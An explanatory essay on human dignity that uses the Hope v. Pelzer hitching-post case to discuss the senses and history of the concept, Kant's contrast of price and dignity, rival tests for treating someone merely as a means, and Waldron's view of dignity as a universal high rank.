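# Dignity as a moral concept: what it means to say a person has dignity, and what may be done to someone who has it

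## What do people mean when they say that a person has dignity?

Many people believe that every human being has an equal worth or status that does not have to be earned, and they call it human dignity. The idea appears in constitutions, human rights treaties, medical ethics and ordinary complaints, usually as a reason why nobody may treat a person in certain ways. The word "dignity" is older than this use and still has several other meanings. Philosophers disagree about what human dignity is, why people have it, and whether it adds anything to the rights that people claim in its name.

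The U.S. Supreme Court appealed to dignity in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), when it let an Alabama prisoner's suit against his guards go ahead. Larry Hope sued in 1995 after the guards handcuffed him to a hitching post with his arms above his shoulders. According to his complaint, which the ACLU's *Hope Triumphs* summarises, they took his shirt and left him in the sun for seven hours with a few sips of water and no chance to use a toilet. When he asked for water, a guard gave some to the dogs and then kicked over the cooler. The Court listed the pain, thirst, exposure to the sun, taunting and risk of humiliation, in a passage that the SPLC's *Hope v. Pelzer* quotes. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the guards had treated Hope "in a way antithetical to human dignity", as Fox News reported in *Supreme Court calls prison punishment unconstitutional, allows inmate to sue*.

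That last remark adds a complaint to the list of injuries. It implies that Hope had something the guards should have respected but did not. He still had it even though he was a convict whom the guards were punishing for earlier misconduct.

### Four senses of the word

Hope's situation rules out most of what an English speaker might mean by "dignity". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dignity*, the historian of philosophy Remy Debes sorts the meanings into four groups, which he admits are rough.

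People often mean that a person has a certain bearing, marked by composure, gravity and self-possession under strain. Rosen (2009), in *Replies to Jeremy Waldron*, tells of a friend who arrived for treatment at a cancer hospital and found press photographers fighting for a picture of a dying celebrity. "Give her some dignity!" she shouted. The friend wanted them to let the woman keep some control over how the world saw her. A closely related meaning is integrity, or living up to one's own or one's community's standards of conduct. Someone who will not beg a former employer for her job back may say that she has her dignity to think of. The word can also mean social rank, as in the dignity of a judge or a bishop. And it can mean human dignity, the equal worth or status of all human beings.

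People have bearing, integrity and rank in different amounts, and they can lose any of them. Hope had almost no rank, and his conduct had not earned him dignity, so Stevens's sentence makes sense only if he meant human dignity, which is the subject of this report. The other senses still matter because philosophers often draw on them to explain human dignity.

Confusing the senses of dignity leads to bad arguments. In *Is human dignity the ground of human rights?*, den Hartogh describes a young Muslim lawyer in the Netherlands who refused to stand when the judges came into court, because Islam teaches that all human beings have equal dignity. Den Hartogh replies that they do have equal dignity as human beings, but that judges also have dignity as judges, and refusing to acknowledge it comes close to denying their authority. The lawyer's argument needs another premise, that deference to an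 office insults everyone who does not hold it.

### From Roman rank to the Universal Declaration

In ancient Rome, *dignitas* was the status of senators and consuls. Toscano (2011) explains in *Human Dignity as High Moral Status* that a man could gain it by appointment to high office, could lose it, and had to behave as the position demanded while he held it. Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, defined it in this sense as the honourable authority of someone who deserves reverence. But in *De officiis*, his book on duties, he applied the word to all human beings. He wrote that cattle care only for bodily satisfaction while the human mind grows by study and reflection, so sensual pleasure is unworthy of the dignity of the human race.

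Cicero drew a conclusion from this about how a human being ought to live, but not about what others may do to him. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall therefore denies that Cicero had today's concept of dignity. Toscano makes a similar point, drawing on the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen, who finds one pattern of thought in Cicero and in later Christian and Renaissance writers. On this view, reason or freedom raises human beings above the rest of nature, and this dignity gives them a duty, primarily to themselves, to use those gifts properly.

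Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) is often treated as the Renaissance source of the modern idea of dignity, largely because of its title, which Pico did not give it. The historian Brian Copenhaver found the word *dignitas* only twice in the speech, and neither use attributes dignity to human beings except as something to aspire to. That aspiration was to escape the body and become an angel.

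Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, came closer. He saw some dignity in the very name "man", and he noticed that people fall back on it when someone insults them, by saying "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself." Hope could have said this to the guard with the water. The speaker mentions no office or merit. He exercises what is now called standing to claim, the authority to demand treatment from others and hold them to account, and he assumes that the person insulting him can understand the demand. Darwall regards this as the first real link between dignity and rights.

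In a book published in 1785, Immanuel Kant contrasted things that have a price with things that are above all price and have *Würde*, a worth that nothing else can replace. His translators rendered *Würde* as "dignity", and many philosophers trace the word's modern meaning to this book. Debes, in *A History of Human Dignity*, doubts this, mainly because few people in Britain were reading Kant. The first serious English edition of Kant's book came out in 1836, and Debes judges that Kant had little influence on English-language moral philosophy before about 1870.

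Debes finds more broadly that "dignity", *dignité* and *dignitas* had no settled use as words for the unearned worth of all persons until roughly 1830 to 1850. The word "dignity" does not occur in the American Declaration of Independence, and in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, "dignities" are public offices. The French decree abolishing slavery in 1848 described slavery as an assault upon human dignity. In 1948 the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which refers to the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. Its drafters only set dignity and rights side by side. As Toscano points out, the statement that rights derive from dignity came with the human rights covenants of 1966.

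The idea of human dignity may be older than the modern use of the word. English abolitionists attacked slavery without using "dignity" in this sense, and they plainly thought that the enslaved had a claim on everyone else. Debes also sees a drift towards the modern meaning in Samuel Johnson's *Dictionary* of 1755, which gives "the same degree of dignity" as one definition of equality. This evidence is thin, since two earls have the same degree of dignity in the old sense too. The history does show that nobody can settle the meaning of human dignity by tracing the word back to one authority. Rosen regards the 1948 text as a compromise between traditions, chiefly Catholic and liberal, that had meant different things by it.

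### Worth, status and respect

Rosen's Catholic examples show how different those things could be. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, defined dignity as a thing's goodness on account of itself. Pope Leo XIII wrote in 1880 that a wife must obey her husband, and that her obedience should lack neither honour nor dignity. Leo's sentence is coherent if dignity is a kind of worth, because something in a low position can still have great worth. But it is hard to see how the wife has dignity if it is a status that everyone holds equally.

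Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who holds that dignity is a high rank now extended to everybody, distinguishes worth from status by the response each calls for. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), he writes that people promote, protect or treasure what has worth, while the fitting response to someone who holds a ranking status is to respect and defer to them. A person's worth may well explain why she has a status, but the two are still distinct. Toscano adds that worth usually comes in degrees, whereas a status of this kind has a threshold, and whoever reaches it has the status in full. This suits a dignity that everyone is meant to share equally.

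Toscano also notes that a status has to be spelled out in rules, as prohibitions, obligations and permissions. If Hope had moral status, so that he counted for his own sake and the guards could wrong him, they would still need to know which acts that ruled out and which it required. Any plausible list would forbid them to leave him chained in the sun as a punishment, require them to give him water, and permit them to keep him in prison. The exact limits are open to argument. In 1998 a federal judge barred the hitching post as Alabama used it but told the state that it could try to devise a more humane version, Fox News reported. Alabama gave up the practice instead.

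People who agree about all this may still disagree about why Hope had dignity. What defines dignity is one question, and what gives a being dignity, its ground, is another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four defining features commonly found in international law. Human dignity is universal (every human person has it), inalienable (it comes with being human), unconditional (no one has to do anything to keep it) and overriding (it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations). These features don't identify the ground. Candidates include rational agency, membership of the species, the capacity to suffer, the capacity for caring relationships, and creation in the image of God. A believer and an atheist can therefore sign the same declaration and mean the same thing by "dignity" but disagree about its ground. Debes complains that twentieth-century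 writers often failed to say which of the two questions they were answering.

Nearly everyone thinks dignity calls for respect, but "respect" is ambiguous as well. In 1977 Darwall distinguished two kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) treats his distinction as the most influential in the field. Recognition respect means giving a fact about someone its proper weight when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or conduct, which people can earn and lose. Hope's guards may have thought him a thoroughly bad man, and nothing in the case rules out that they were right. That would have excused them from appraisal respect, but it had no bearing on whether they owed him water.

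Only recognition respect can be due to everyone, because esteem depends on conduct and not everyone behaves well. But the definition refers to a fact about someone without specifying which fact. Standing when a judge enters is also recognition respect, and the relevant fact there is that she holds an office. For human dignity, the fact must be true of both Hope and the judge. Philosophers also disagree about how much this respect requires. Some think it forbids humiliating a person or treating her as a mere object. Others think it also includes positive duties, such as trying to see things from her point of view or helping her achieve her aims.

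### How can people violate what nobody can lose?

Talk of human dignity seems to run into a contradiction almost at once. People commonly say both of these things:

- Every human being has dignity for as long as he or she lives, and nothing that anyone does can take it away.
- Slavery and torture are wrong because they take people's dignity away.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Waldron quotes, concluded that the concept produces "outright contradictions at every turn".

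Waldron argues that people can use "dignity" both to name the status that every human being has and to demand that others respect that status in practice. He compares this to how people talk about freedom. He sees nothing odd in declaring that all men are born free and then complaining that so many are born into slavery, though the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham made fun of people who did so. In a slave society, a man may be legally free but still in chains because someone enslaved him by mistake or ignored his emancipation. People can say "he is free" to state his status and "free him" to demand that others honour it.

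On this reading, the second statement should say that torture is wrong because the torturer acts as if his victim had no dignity, when the victim has it throughout. This removes the contradiction. It also fits Hope's case better, because if the first hour on the post had stripped him of his dignity, the guards would have had nothing left to violate in the other six. A thief likewise violates an owner's right without ending it, which is why the owner can demand the goods back. The German constitution opens by declaring that human dignity is inviolable. This makes good sense as a statement of what nobody may do, though it would be false as a report of what happens to people.

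So Waldron's answer succeeds against Pinker's charge, but it accounts less well for some of what victims say. Survivors of torture sometimes report that they lost their dignity and could not get it back. They are describing a change in themselves, and telling them that their status was intact all along does not address it. Rosen's friend, too, asked the photographers to *give* the dying woman some dignity, as if she lacked it.

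Den Hartogh's account can accommodate these remarks. He defines dignity in general as an elevated status that makes deference appropriate, and points out that one being can have several such statuses on different grounds. A mayor can have dignity because of his office and lack it because of how he behaves. A person has human dignity simply as a human being and cannot lose it, whereas personal dignity depends on the person's condition and comportment, so it comes in degrees and others can destroy it. By destroying the victim's personal dignity and the basis of the victim's self-respect, a torturer violates the victim's human dignity. Den Hartogh does not think this is all that is wrong with torture, since torture also hurts and even a cat can be tortured.

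This explains how the survivor can be telling the truth, but it does not replace Waldron's answer, because a person can lose personal dignity without suffering a violation of human dignity, and vice versa. Suppose that Hope kept his composure for all seven hours. His personal dignity would have survived, perhaps even grown, but the guards would still have violated his human dignity. A man who gets drunk and falls into a fountain loses personal dignity, though no one has violated his human dignity. A helpless patient may also lose some personal dignity when a nurse washes him, through no fault of hers. Den Hartogh's distinction accounts for the loss, but we also need an account of what the status forbids to explain why some ways of causing that loss wrong a person and others do not.

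Both answers also rest on the assumption that human dignity cannot be lost. They show that this claim is consistent with saying that dignity can be violated, but not that the claim is true. Its truth depends on why people have dignity. If they have it because they have immortal souls, torture cannot take it away. If they have it because they can reason and choose, then severe trauma or a blow to the head might end it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dignity observes. Anyone who holds that dignity cannot be lost must therefore base it on something that lasts as long as the person does.

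Another solution is to reject the first statement. Bird (2021) denies that dignity is an inherent worth or status of individuals and reinterprets it as a social relation that consists partly in attitudes of respect. Disrespect can then literally damage dignity, so the survivor's report needs no reinterpretation. But this view has difficulty with people whom nobody respects. Hope, alone with his guards, seems to have had no such relation to appeal to. Bird could reply that the relation extends across a whole society, so a few guards cannot destroy it. But slave societies withheld respect from entire classes of people, and the French decree of 1848 condemned slavery as an assault on a dignity that the slaves already had.

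## What did Kant mean by a worth that has no price?

If slaves had a dignity that their whole society denied them, it cannot have depended on what anyone thought of them. Immanuel Kant tried to show how human beings could have that kind of worth in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, the 1785 book in which he contrasts price with dignity. The argument takes up about nine pages (4:428 to 4:436 in the standard German edition). Kant begins by asking what could give people a duty that does not depend on what they want.

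### From relative ends to the Formula of Humanity

Many instructions apply only to people who want a particular thing. Someone who wants to catch the eight o'clock train has to leave the house by half past seven, but if she stops wanting to catch it, she can stay in bed. Kant calls this kind of instruction a hypothetical imperative. Catching the train is a relative end, because its worth depends on her desires. Moral demands don't seem to depend on desires in this way. A man who has promised to repay a loan still has a duty to repay it even if he no longer wants to. A categorical imperative, in Kant's terms, is a demand that holds whatever a person wants, so relative ends cannot support one.

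Kant argues at 4:428 that if something's mere existence had absolute worth, it would be an end in itself and could be the basis for a categorical imperative. He looks for such a thing by elimination. The objects people want do not qualify, because they would be worthless if nobody wanted them. The wants themselves do not qualify either, because Kant thinks every rational being must wish to be free of them. (This is hard to believe, and in a later book on religion he wrote that natural inclinations, considered in themselves, are good.) Beings without reason, which he calls things, have only relative worth, as means. That leaves rational beings, whom he calls persons.

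Elimination shows only that persons are the best candidates. Kant also argues that each person necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, that everyone else does the same on the same rational ground, and that each must therefore grant to others what he claims for himself. The argument is weakest where it claims that the ground is the same. If a man values his existence because it is his, his neighbour has a matching reason to value hers, but neither yet has a reason to value the other's. Kant needs them to value themselves as rational beings, because they have that in common. He admits in a note that he is only postulating this shared ground for now, and promises to justify it in the last section of the book.

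Kant concludes that we must use humanity, our own or anyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Philosophers call this the Formula of Humanity. "Humanity" here means rational nature, roughly the capacity to set ends and act on principles, not the human species. The formula allows people to use one another as means if they also treat one another as ends. For example, a diner can use a waiter to get dinner while the waiter uses the diner to earn a tip, without either wronging the other.

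Kant applies the formula to four examples. In two of them, someone uses a person merely as a means. One man kills himself to escape a miserable life, and another borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. Nobody is used in the other two, where one man neglects his talents and another, who is comfortably off, refuses to help people in distress. Kant concedes that humanity could survive if everyone lived like that. But he thinks that treating humanity as an end in itself requires more than leaving people alone, and that we must also, as far as possible, make other people's ends our own. So a passer-by with a full bottle of water who ignored Larry Hope on the hitching post would also have violated the formula, even without using Hope as a means.

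### Price, dignity and autonomy

Kant argues that if a law came to us from outside, we would obey it only because of some interest, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment, so it would be hypothetical. A categorical law must be one that the rational will gives itself. Kant calls this autonomy. He imagines all rational beings as members of a "realm of ends", a community in which each member makes laws that bind everyone, including themselves. In the realm of ends, he writes at 4:434, everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

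Kant distinguishes two kinds of price. Things that serve common human needs, such as skill and hard work, have a market price. Things that please us without serving a need, such as wit and a lively imagination, have an affective price, which some translators call a "fancy price". Kant's examples of dignity, or inner worth, are keeping one's promises and being kind on principle.

To see what "no equivalent" means, suppose a man borrows his neighbour's drill, ruins it and buys her another of the same model. She has no complaint left, since the new drill does everything the old one did. Now suppose a nurse neglects a patient, Ana, who dies, and then works all night to save another patient, Ben. The ward has as many living patients as if the nurse had looked after Ana and let Ben die. But Ben does not make up for the loss of Ana, and nobody could decently tell her family that he did.

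But being irreplaceable is not enough for dignity. If the drill had belonged to the neighbour's late father, she might feel that no other drill would do, but its special worth would disappear if she stopped caring about him. Ana's worth does not depend on anyone's attachment to her.

Bader explains in *The dignity of humanity* that, for Kant, everything useful has a price, including persons, but persons are set apart by also having dignity. If Ana was a plumber who had half finished a kitchen, another plumber can replace her in that job but not as a person. It can still be permissible to choose between persons, even though they have no equivalent. A doctor with one dose and two patients has to leave one of them without it, and she does not thereby treat the survivor as a substitute for the other. The contrast with price does not settle the harder question of whether anyone may sacrifice one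 person to save several.

At 4:436 Kant says this worth comes from autonomy, in human beings and in any other rational being. On a natural reading, Hope had dignity because he was capable of giving himself a moral law, whether or not he kept it. But Kant is not consistent about what has dignity. At 4:435 he attributes it to "morality and humanity, insofar as it is capable of morality", but the examples that follow are good dispositions, which many people lack. A page later he attributes it to lawmaking itself.

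### Is dignity a value?

On what may be called the standard reading, every human being has a value, and we must respect them because of it. Bader names Christine Korsgaard, Allen Wood and Paul Guyer as its leading defenders. They disagree about where the value lies. Kumar (2021) explains in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* that Korsgaard and Wood locate it in the capacity to set ends, while Guyer locates it in freedom. Bader objects to the first view by citing Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant grants that a man's ability to set himself ends makes him more useful, but says that this gives him only a price.

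Several passages support the standard reading. At 4:428 Kant looks for something of absolute worth to ground a categorical imperative, and at 4:435 he equates dignity with inner worth. At 4:434 he writes that reason connects each person's maxims (the principles on which he acts) with every other will "from the idea of the dignity of a rational being". These passages read as if dignity comes first and duty follows from it.

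Sensen (2009) argues in *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity* that scholars have built this picture on a few passages and that it does not fit the rest. In his view, Kant uses "dignity" to mean that one thing is raised above another, and the context shows which things. A monarch has dignity because he ranks above his subjects, and human beings have it because their freedom raises them above the rest of nature. In the passage about price, morality is raised above everything else that might move the will, because it alone should be valued unconditionally. On this reading, Kant's idea of dignity is closer to that of Cicero and the Stoics than to that of the Universal Declaration.

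If dignity is only elevation, the duty to respect people must come from somewhere else. In his 2011 book, *Kant on Human Dignity*, Sensen answers that reason commands it directly. If the duty rested on a value we found in other people, the will would take its law from outside itself, which would destroy autonomy. Baiasu, in *Dignity, Law and Value*, calls this view the Strong Priority Thesis, on which the moral law comes first and determines what has value. The line in Kant that fits it best is "nothing has a worth except that which the law determines for it" (4:436).

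Kumar replies that Kant ascribes dignity to both morality and humanity, so he may well mean that both have it. Kant also calls morality the "condition" under which a rational being can be an end in itself, and a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. At 4:440, Kant adds that people have dignity insofar as they make the moral law, not insofar as they are subject to it. Kumar concludes that the dignity of the law and the dignity of human beings support each other.

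These replies make it hard to deny that Kant ascribes dignity to human beings themselves, but they are weaker against Sensen's main claim. He could accept that lawmaking elevates human beings and still deny that this elevation is the reason for respecting them. The remark at 4:434 is a bigger problem for him, because Kant seems to use dignity there to help explain why we owe each other anything. Sensen's view is also a little unsatisfying as philosophy. A Kantian who holds it has to cite a command of reason to explain why the guards should have given Hope water, but many people would expect the explanation to mention something about Hope.

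Bader agrees with Sensen that dignity is not a value, but he objects to treating the word as redundant. He reads dignity as a status. One of his arguments starts from the first sentence of Kant's first section, where Kant declares that only a good will is good without limitation. A good will puts duty before self-love, and many people lack one, though they all have humanity. If the absolute worth of humanity were unlimited goodness, Kant would have contradicted himself by attributing that goodness to something other than a good will. Bader also observes that, for Kant, what is good is a state of affairs that someone should bring about, such as a person's being happy. Persons are not like that, since they exist before anyone acts. This may explain why Kant never considers happiness or the good will, the obvious candidates for something good, when he searches for an end in itself. He seems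 to have been asking which existing beings have a certain standing.

Another of Bader's arguments is less convincing. He claims that a single value could not support both the ban on false promises and the duty to help, because we respect things that exist and promote things that do not exist yet, and nothing can both exist and not yet exist. But someone who values a friend has reason both not to lie to her and to make her life go better, and these reasons do not obviously need different sources.

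Bader explains the status through Kant's best-known test, which allows people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. The borrower fails it because if everyone in need made lying promises, nobody would believe them. The test needs a domain, since we have to know *for whom* the maxim must be able to hold. A man may break up a chair for firewood without asking whether the chair could treat him the same way. He may not treat another person this way, because persons belong to the domain and chairs do not. To have dignity is to belong to this domain. The moral law applies only to those who belong, and it applies to wicked people, so they belong too. Hope's guards therefore treated him as if he were outside a domain to which he and they equally belonged.

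Bader's reading explains better than the others why someone with a bad will has full dignity. Its main difficulty is that Kant keeps using the word "worth" in passages that Bader takes to be about status. The text probably cannot settle which reading is right. But if Kant meant what he wrote at 4:436, no value can be the starting point of his ethics, and defenders of the standard reading have to explain that line away.

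### When does someone use another person merely as a means?

All these readings keep the Formula of Humanity, but its most famous part is also its least clear. Kant says in one sentence that the false promise is wrong because the lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower is treating him, and so cannot share the end of the borrower's action. Kant does not explain what kind of impossibility he means, or what exactly the lender cannot agree to.

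Treating a person merely as a means requires using him. In *Treating Persons as Means*, Kerstein discusses the proposal that an agent uses someone if she does something to or with him to achieve an end, and intends his presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a child slipping through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, who is only in her way.

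Philosophers have offered several tests for when one person treats another merely as a means. For Onora O'Neill, the test is whether the person being used can consent, in the sense that he could stop the use by refusing. For Korsgaard, it is whether the user's behaviour prevents the other person from choosing whether to contribute to her end. Derek Parfit looks at the user's attitude. On his rough definition, she treats someone merely as a means if she uses him and regards him as a mere tool, ignoring his well-being and moral claims.

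On Kerstein's account of sharing an end, the person being used cannot share the user's end if pursuing it would defeat an end of his own that he would refuse to give up, even if he knew the likely effects. The user's end here is what she aims to get directly from using him, not her ultimate purpose. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, proposes that people use others merely as means unless, as a matter of moral principle, they make the use conditional on the other's actual consent.

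We can try these tests on three cases. In the first, a borrower makes the false promise Kant describes. In the second, devised by Kerstein, a passenger takes a taxi to the airport, unaware that someone has hypnotised the driver into believing he cannot refuse any request. In the third, a man under fire seizes a bystander to use as a shield. Most people would say the borrower and the man under fire use someone merely as a means, but the passenger does not.

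| Someone uses another merely as a means if … | False promise | Taxi driver | Bystander as shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| the other cannot stop the use by refusing (O'Neill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the user's behaviour takes away the other's choice (Korsgaard) | Yes | No | Yes |
| the user regards the other as a mere tool (Parfit) | Depends on the borrower | Depends on the passenger | Depends on the man |
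| the other cannot share the user's direct end (Kerstein) | Yes, with most lenders | No, with most drivers | Unclear |
| the user does not make the use conditional on consent (Kleingeld) | Yes | No | Yes |

O'Neill's, Korsgaard's and Kleingeld's accounts all give the right answer about the false promise, because the lender does not know what the borrower is really doing and so cannot refuse it. Korsgaard adds that if the lender saw through the promise, he could only pretend to accept it. Parfit's test gives the wrong answer for many borrowers. A borrower who would never lie to a lender whom the loss would bankrupt has some concern for the lender and does not regard him as a mere tool, yet Kant would still condemn him. Kerstein's test gives the right answer when the lender wants his money back. But a generous friend who would gladly have given the money away can share the borrower's end, so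 the test does not rule out telling him the same lie.

The tests of O'Neill and Korsgaard seem too strict in other cases of deception. A man who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise gives her no chance to refuse her part in the plan, but few people would accuse him of using her merely as a means. Kerstein's test explains why, since the sister-in-law would also want the party to be a surprise. Korsgaard's test also counts against lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask him the way.

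The taxi driver is a problem for O'Neill because he cannot refuse, yet the passenger has done nothing wrong. A defender could reply that the test should apply to the passenger's maxim and not to the driver's state of mind. Her maxim is to hire drivers who are willing to take her, and a driver can agree to that. Kleingeld reads O'Neill this way, as asking whether others can agree to the agent's maxim. But that makes the test too broad. If a man lets a woman drown because he never helps anybody, she cannot agree to his maxim, even though he is not using her.

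Korsgaard's test clears the passenger because the hypnotist, not the passenger, took away the driver's choice. But it would also clear a passenger who knew about the hypnosis and made him drive all night for nothing. Kerstein describes a worse case of the same kind, in which a man sexually assaults someone whom another person has drugged. So it is not enough to ask whether someone caused the helplessness of the person they use. Kerstein's own test has a different problem. If the driver was desperate to get home to a sick child, he could not share the passenger's end, so the test would count against her even though she had no way of knowing that. The natural solution is to ask what it was reasonable for her to believe.

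Parfit accepts that his test does not reliably identify wrong acts. He imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her however suited him, but who pays for his coffee like anyone else. On Parfit's definition, the gangster treats her merely as a means, yet he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee.

With the bystander, Parfit's test fails in the other direction. The man who grabs her to stop bullets may hate what he is doing, and he might have let go of a child. If so, he does not regard her as a mere tool. Parfit can still condemn the act on other grounds, but he cannot say that the man uses her merely as a means. Parfit also suggests that we do not use people merely as means if we try, and manage, to use them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. If the man was protecting five people behind him, the bystander might have had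 sufficient reason to consent, and he would then not be using her merely as a means, even while she was screaming at him to stop.

O'Neill's test gives the right answer about the bystander, but it would give the same answer if the man had seized one of the gunmen. Kerstein gives the parallel case of a victim who pushes one mugger into another to escape. Most people think this is permissible, so the test needs an exception for those who use attackers to defend themselves or others. Korsgaard's account has a different problem. In another formulation, which Kleingeld quotes, she holds that an action uses someone merely as a means if its very nature makes it impossible to assent to. Somebody could volunteer to be a human shield, so on this wording the man might not have used the bystander merely as a means. Kleingeld makes the same objection with a surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs.

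The result of Kerstein's test depends on how we describe what the man directly aims at. If his end is to have the bystander's body stop the bullets, she cannot share it, because she wants to live. If his end is to avoid being shot, she can share it without inconsistency. The first description seems more natural, but the test does not require us to use it.

Kleingeld's test handles these cases best. The borrower and the man with the shield go ahead without real consent, while an ordinary passenger would look for another taxi if the driver refused. For Kleingeld, it is also not enough that the other person happens to consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects victims for dangerous medical experiments. One victim agrees because he thinks the results will benefit humanity, but the dictator laughs at his consent and would have used him anyway. The dictator therefore uses him merely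 as a means, like the others. Kleingeld supports her reading with notes from Kant's lectures on natural law, in which Kant remarks that a servant must also will the contract if he is to be an end and not merely a means.

The test still has awkward results. Kerstein cites the case of a woman who moves so that a stranger's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without asking, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong. In later work Kleingeld describes the prohibition as a ban on taking coercive power over others and using them at one's own discretion. This may help, since the woman has no power over the stranger. Emergencies are harder, because a passer-by who resuscitates an unconscious jogger cannot get her consent. Kleingeld replies that the prohibition does not apply because he is helping her, not using her. But on the definition of use that Kerstein discusses, even a doctor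 who treats a patient for the patient's own good is using the patient.

Kleingeld's reply also depends heavily on the word "use". *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that if the ban on using people merely as means applies only to people we use, then so does the demand to use them as ends. The formula would then give us no duty to help a stranger we are not using, although Kant derives that duty from it.

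Kant thought it wrong to show contempt for people even when one is not using them, so no test for "merely as a means" could cover every wrong he had in mind. The guard who gave water to the dogs in front of Hope may not have been using him for anything. If he wasn't, he still violated the formula by failing to treat Hope as an end in himself.

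## Is dignity a high rank that everyone now holds?

For centuries, law and custom protected people of high rank from things that officials could freely do to a commoner. Guards would probably not have chained a duke to a hitching post, as they did Larry Hope. Waldron thinks that human dignity grew out of this protection. On his account, modern societies raised everybody to noble rank instead of abolishing it, so each person can now expect something like the respect once reserved for the nobility.

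He borrows an image from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with only one caste, a very high one. People are born into it, and nothing they do can remove them from it. Vlastos wrote that even a criminal may not be sentenced to second-class citizenship.

### How privileges became rights

In 1606, officers stopped the coach of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in a London street, touched her with their mace and arrested her for a debt of a thousand pounds. They held her for about a week, until she paid. The Star Chamber, a royal court, ruled the arrest illegal because she had the dignity of a countess and because the law presumed that a countess owned enough land for her creditors to recover their money without arresting her. Commoners in debt had no such protection. Waldron points out that the law now treats all debtors as it treated the countess.

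He finds the same pattern elsewhere. A captured knight could hope for decent treatment under the code of chivalry, while common soldiers could expect abuse and probably slaughter. The Geneva Conventions now forbid captors to humiliate any prisoner. A nobleman was safe from intruders in his fortress, and according to the proverb that an Englishman's home is his castle, a man in a cottage has the same security. Great lords expected a say in affairs of state, and now every citizen has a vote.

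Waldron admits that some privileges cannot spread in this way. Nobody wants to universalise the *droit du seigneur*, a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenant's bride. Others change when everyone has them. A vote can seem trivial when millions of others have one too, though Waldron thinks voters should see it as a peer's right to be consulted.

The law still gives people different statuses, such as bankrupt, soldier, child or convict. But these depend on a person's circumstances or stage of life, and almost anyone might come to hold them. Slavery and the racial categories of apartheid instead divided people into permanent sorts. Waldron holds that human dignity rules out any such division, and that the state should punish every offender like "an errant noble rather than an errant slave". On this view, Alabama could treat Hope as a convict but not as a lower sort of human being.

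This is partly why Waldron calls law the native habitat of dignity. Status is a legal idea, and he thinks law also respects people's dignity in how it ordinarily works. A farmer moves cows with a cattle prod, but a government that wants drivers to slow down publishes a speed limit and mostly relies on them to apply it to themselves. If it accuses a driver of speeding, she can give her side at a hearing, which nobody would hold for a rabid dog. In older legal systems, the authorities extended this trust mainly to people of rank. Athenian courts, for example, accepted a slave's evidence only under torture.

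### Can everyone be high up?

The Grand Inquisitor in Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers* complains that when everybody is somebody, nobody is anybody. In his review of Waldron's 2012 book, Debes similarly worries that if a status is by definition higher or lower than another, a system with only one rank may contain no status at all.

Waldron replies that human beings can hold a high rank compared with other creatures, as they did in the old picture of a chain of being that ran from stones up to God. He also thinks that a status can stay high when everyone has it, because each person can still make demands that all the others must take seriously. Rosen disagrees with Waldron about much else, but he also sees nothing incoherent in everyone having a high rank.

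Only some privileges survive being shared. The countess's freedom from arrest was worth just as much to her once her coachman had it too. But a right to go in to dinner ahead of a baroness would vanish as soon as the baroness could go in ahead of her. Rosen observes that much of high-status life consisted of other people's deference and submission, so it is unclear which parts of it everyone inherits. Sometimes, too, people are now treated as inferiors once were. In his reply to the lectures, Rosen calls Waldron "Jeremy" and notes that superiors once used first names for inferiors, who could not use them back.

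The idea of rank only partly helps us decide which privileges to extend to everyone. It can rule out the *droit du seigneur*, since the bride now has the same rank as the lord, but we can't use it to decide whether everyone should have a castle or just a door that locks. In *On ‘aristocratic’ dignity*, Etinson (2019) argues that a rank calls for suitable surroundings as well as suitable treatment. A judge sits on a raised bench, for example, and the Universal Declaration says that workers should earn enough for an existence worthy of human dignity. This makes it plausible that squalor can violate dignity, but we still have to work out what human beings need before we know how much is enough.

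McJunkin (2015), in *Rank Among Equals*, worries that old privileges may bring old injustices with them. For example, a man whose house was his castle could keep out everyone, including anyone who might have stopped him from beating his wife. Extending that privilege to every man would have made wives' position worse.

Andrea Sangiovanni, a political philosopher who defends moral equality without appealing to dignity, objects that rank is a poor explanation of why torture is wrong. As he reads the aristocratic view, torture is wrong because it makes it hard for the victim to keep a noble bearing, whereas he thinks the suffering and cruelty are surely what matter. Etinson replies that torture can be wrong for other reasons besides violating dignity, and that rank was never just about bearing, since it also governed how others had to behave.

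### Does the history fit?

In 1659 Bossuet, a preacher at the court of Louis XIV, gave a sermon on the eminent dignity of the poor. He did not favor social equality, and Rosen reads him as saying that the poor had great value in the low place God had given them. In 1878 Pope Leo XIII still wrote that God had appointed orders of society that differed in dignity, rights and power. The 1990 Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam grants women equal dignity but, as Rosen notes, not equal rights. None of these examples looks like the gradual promotion of commoners to the nobility. History News Network's *Dignity's Due* likewise objects that for most of modern history the concept of dignity raised some people above others.

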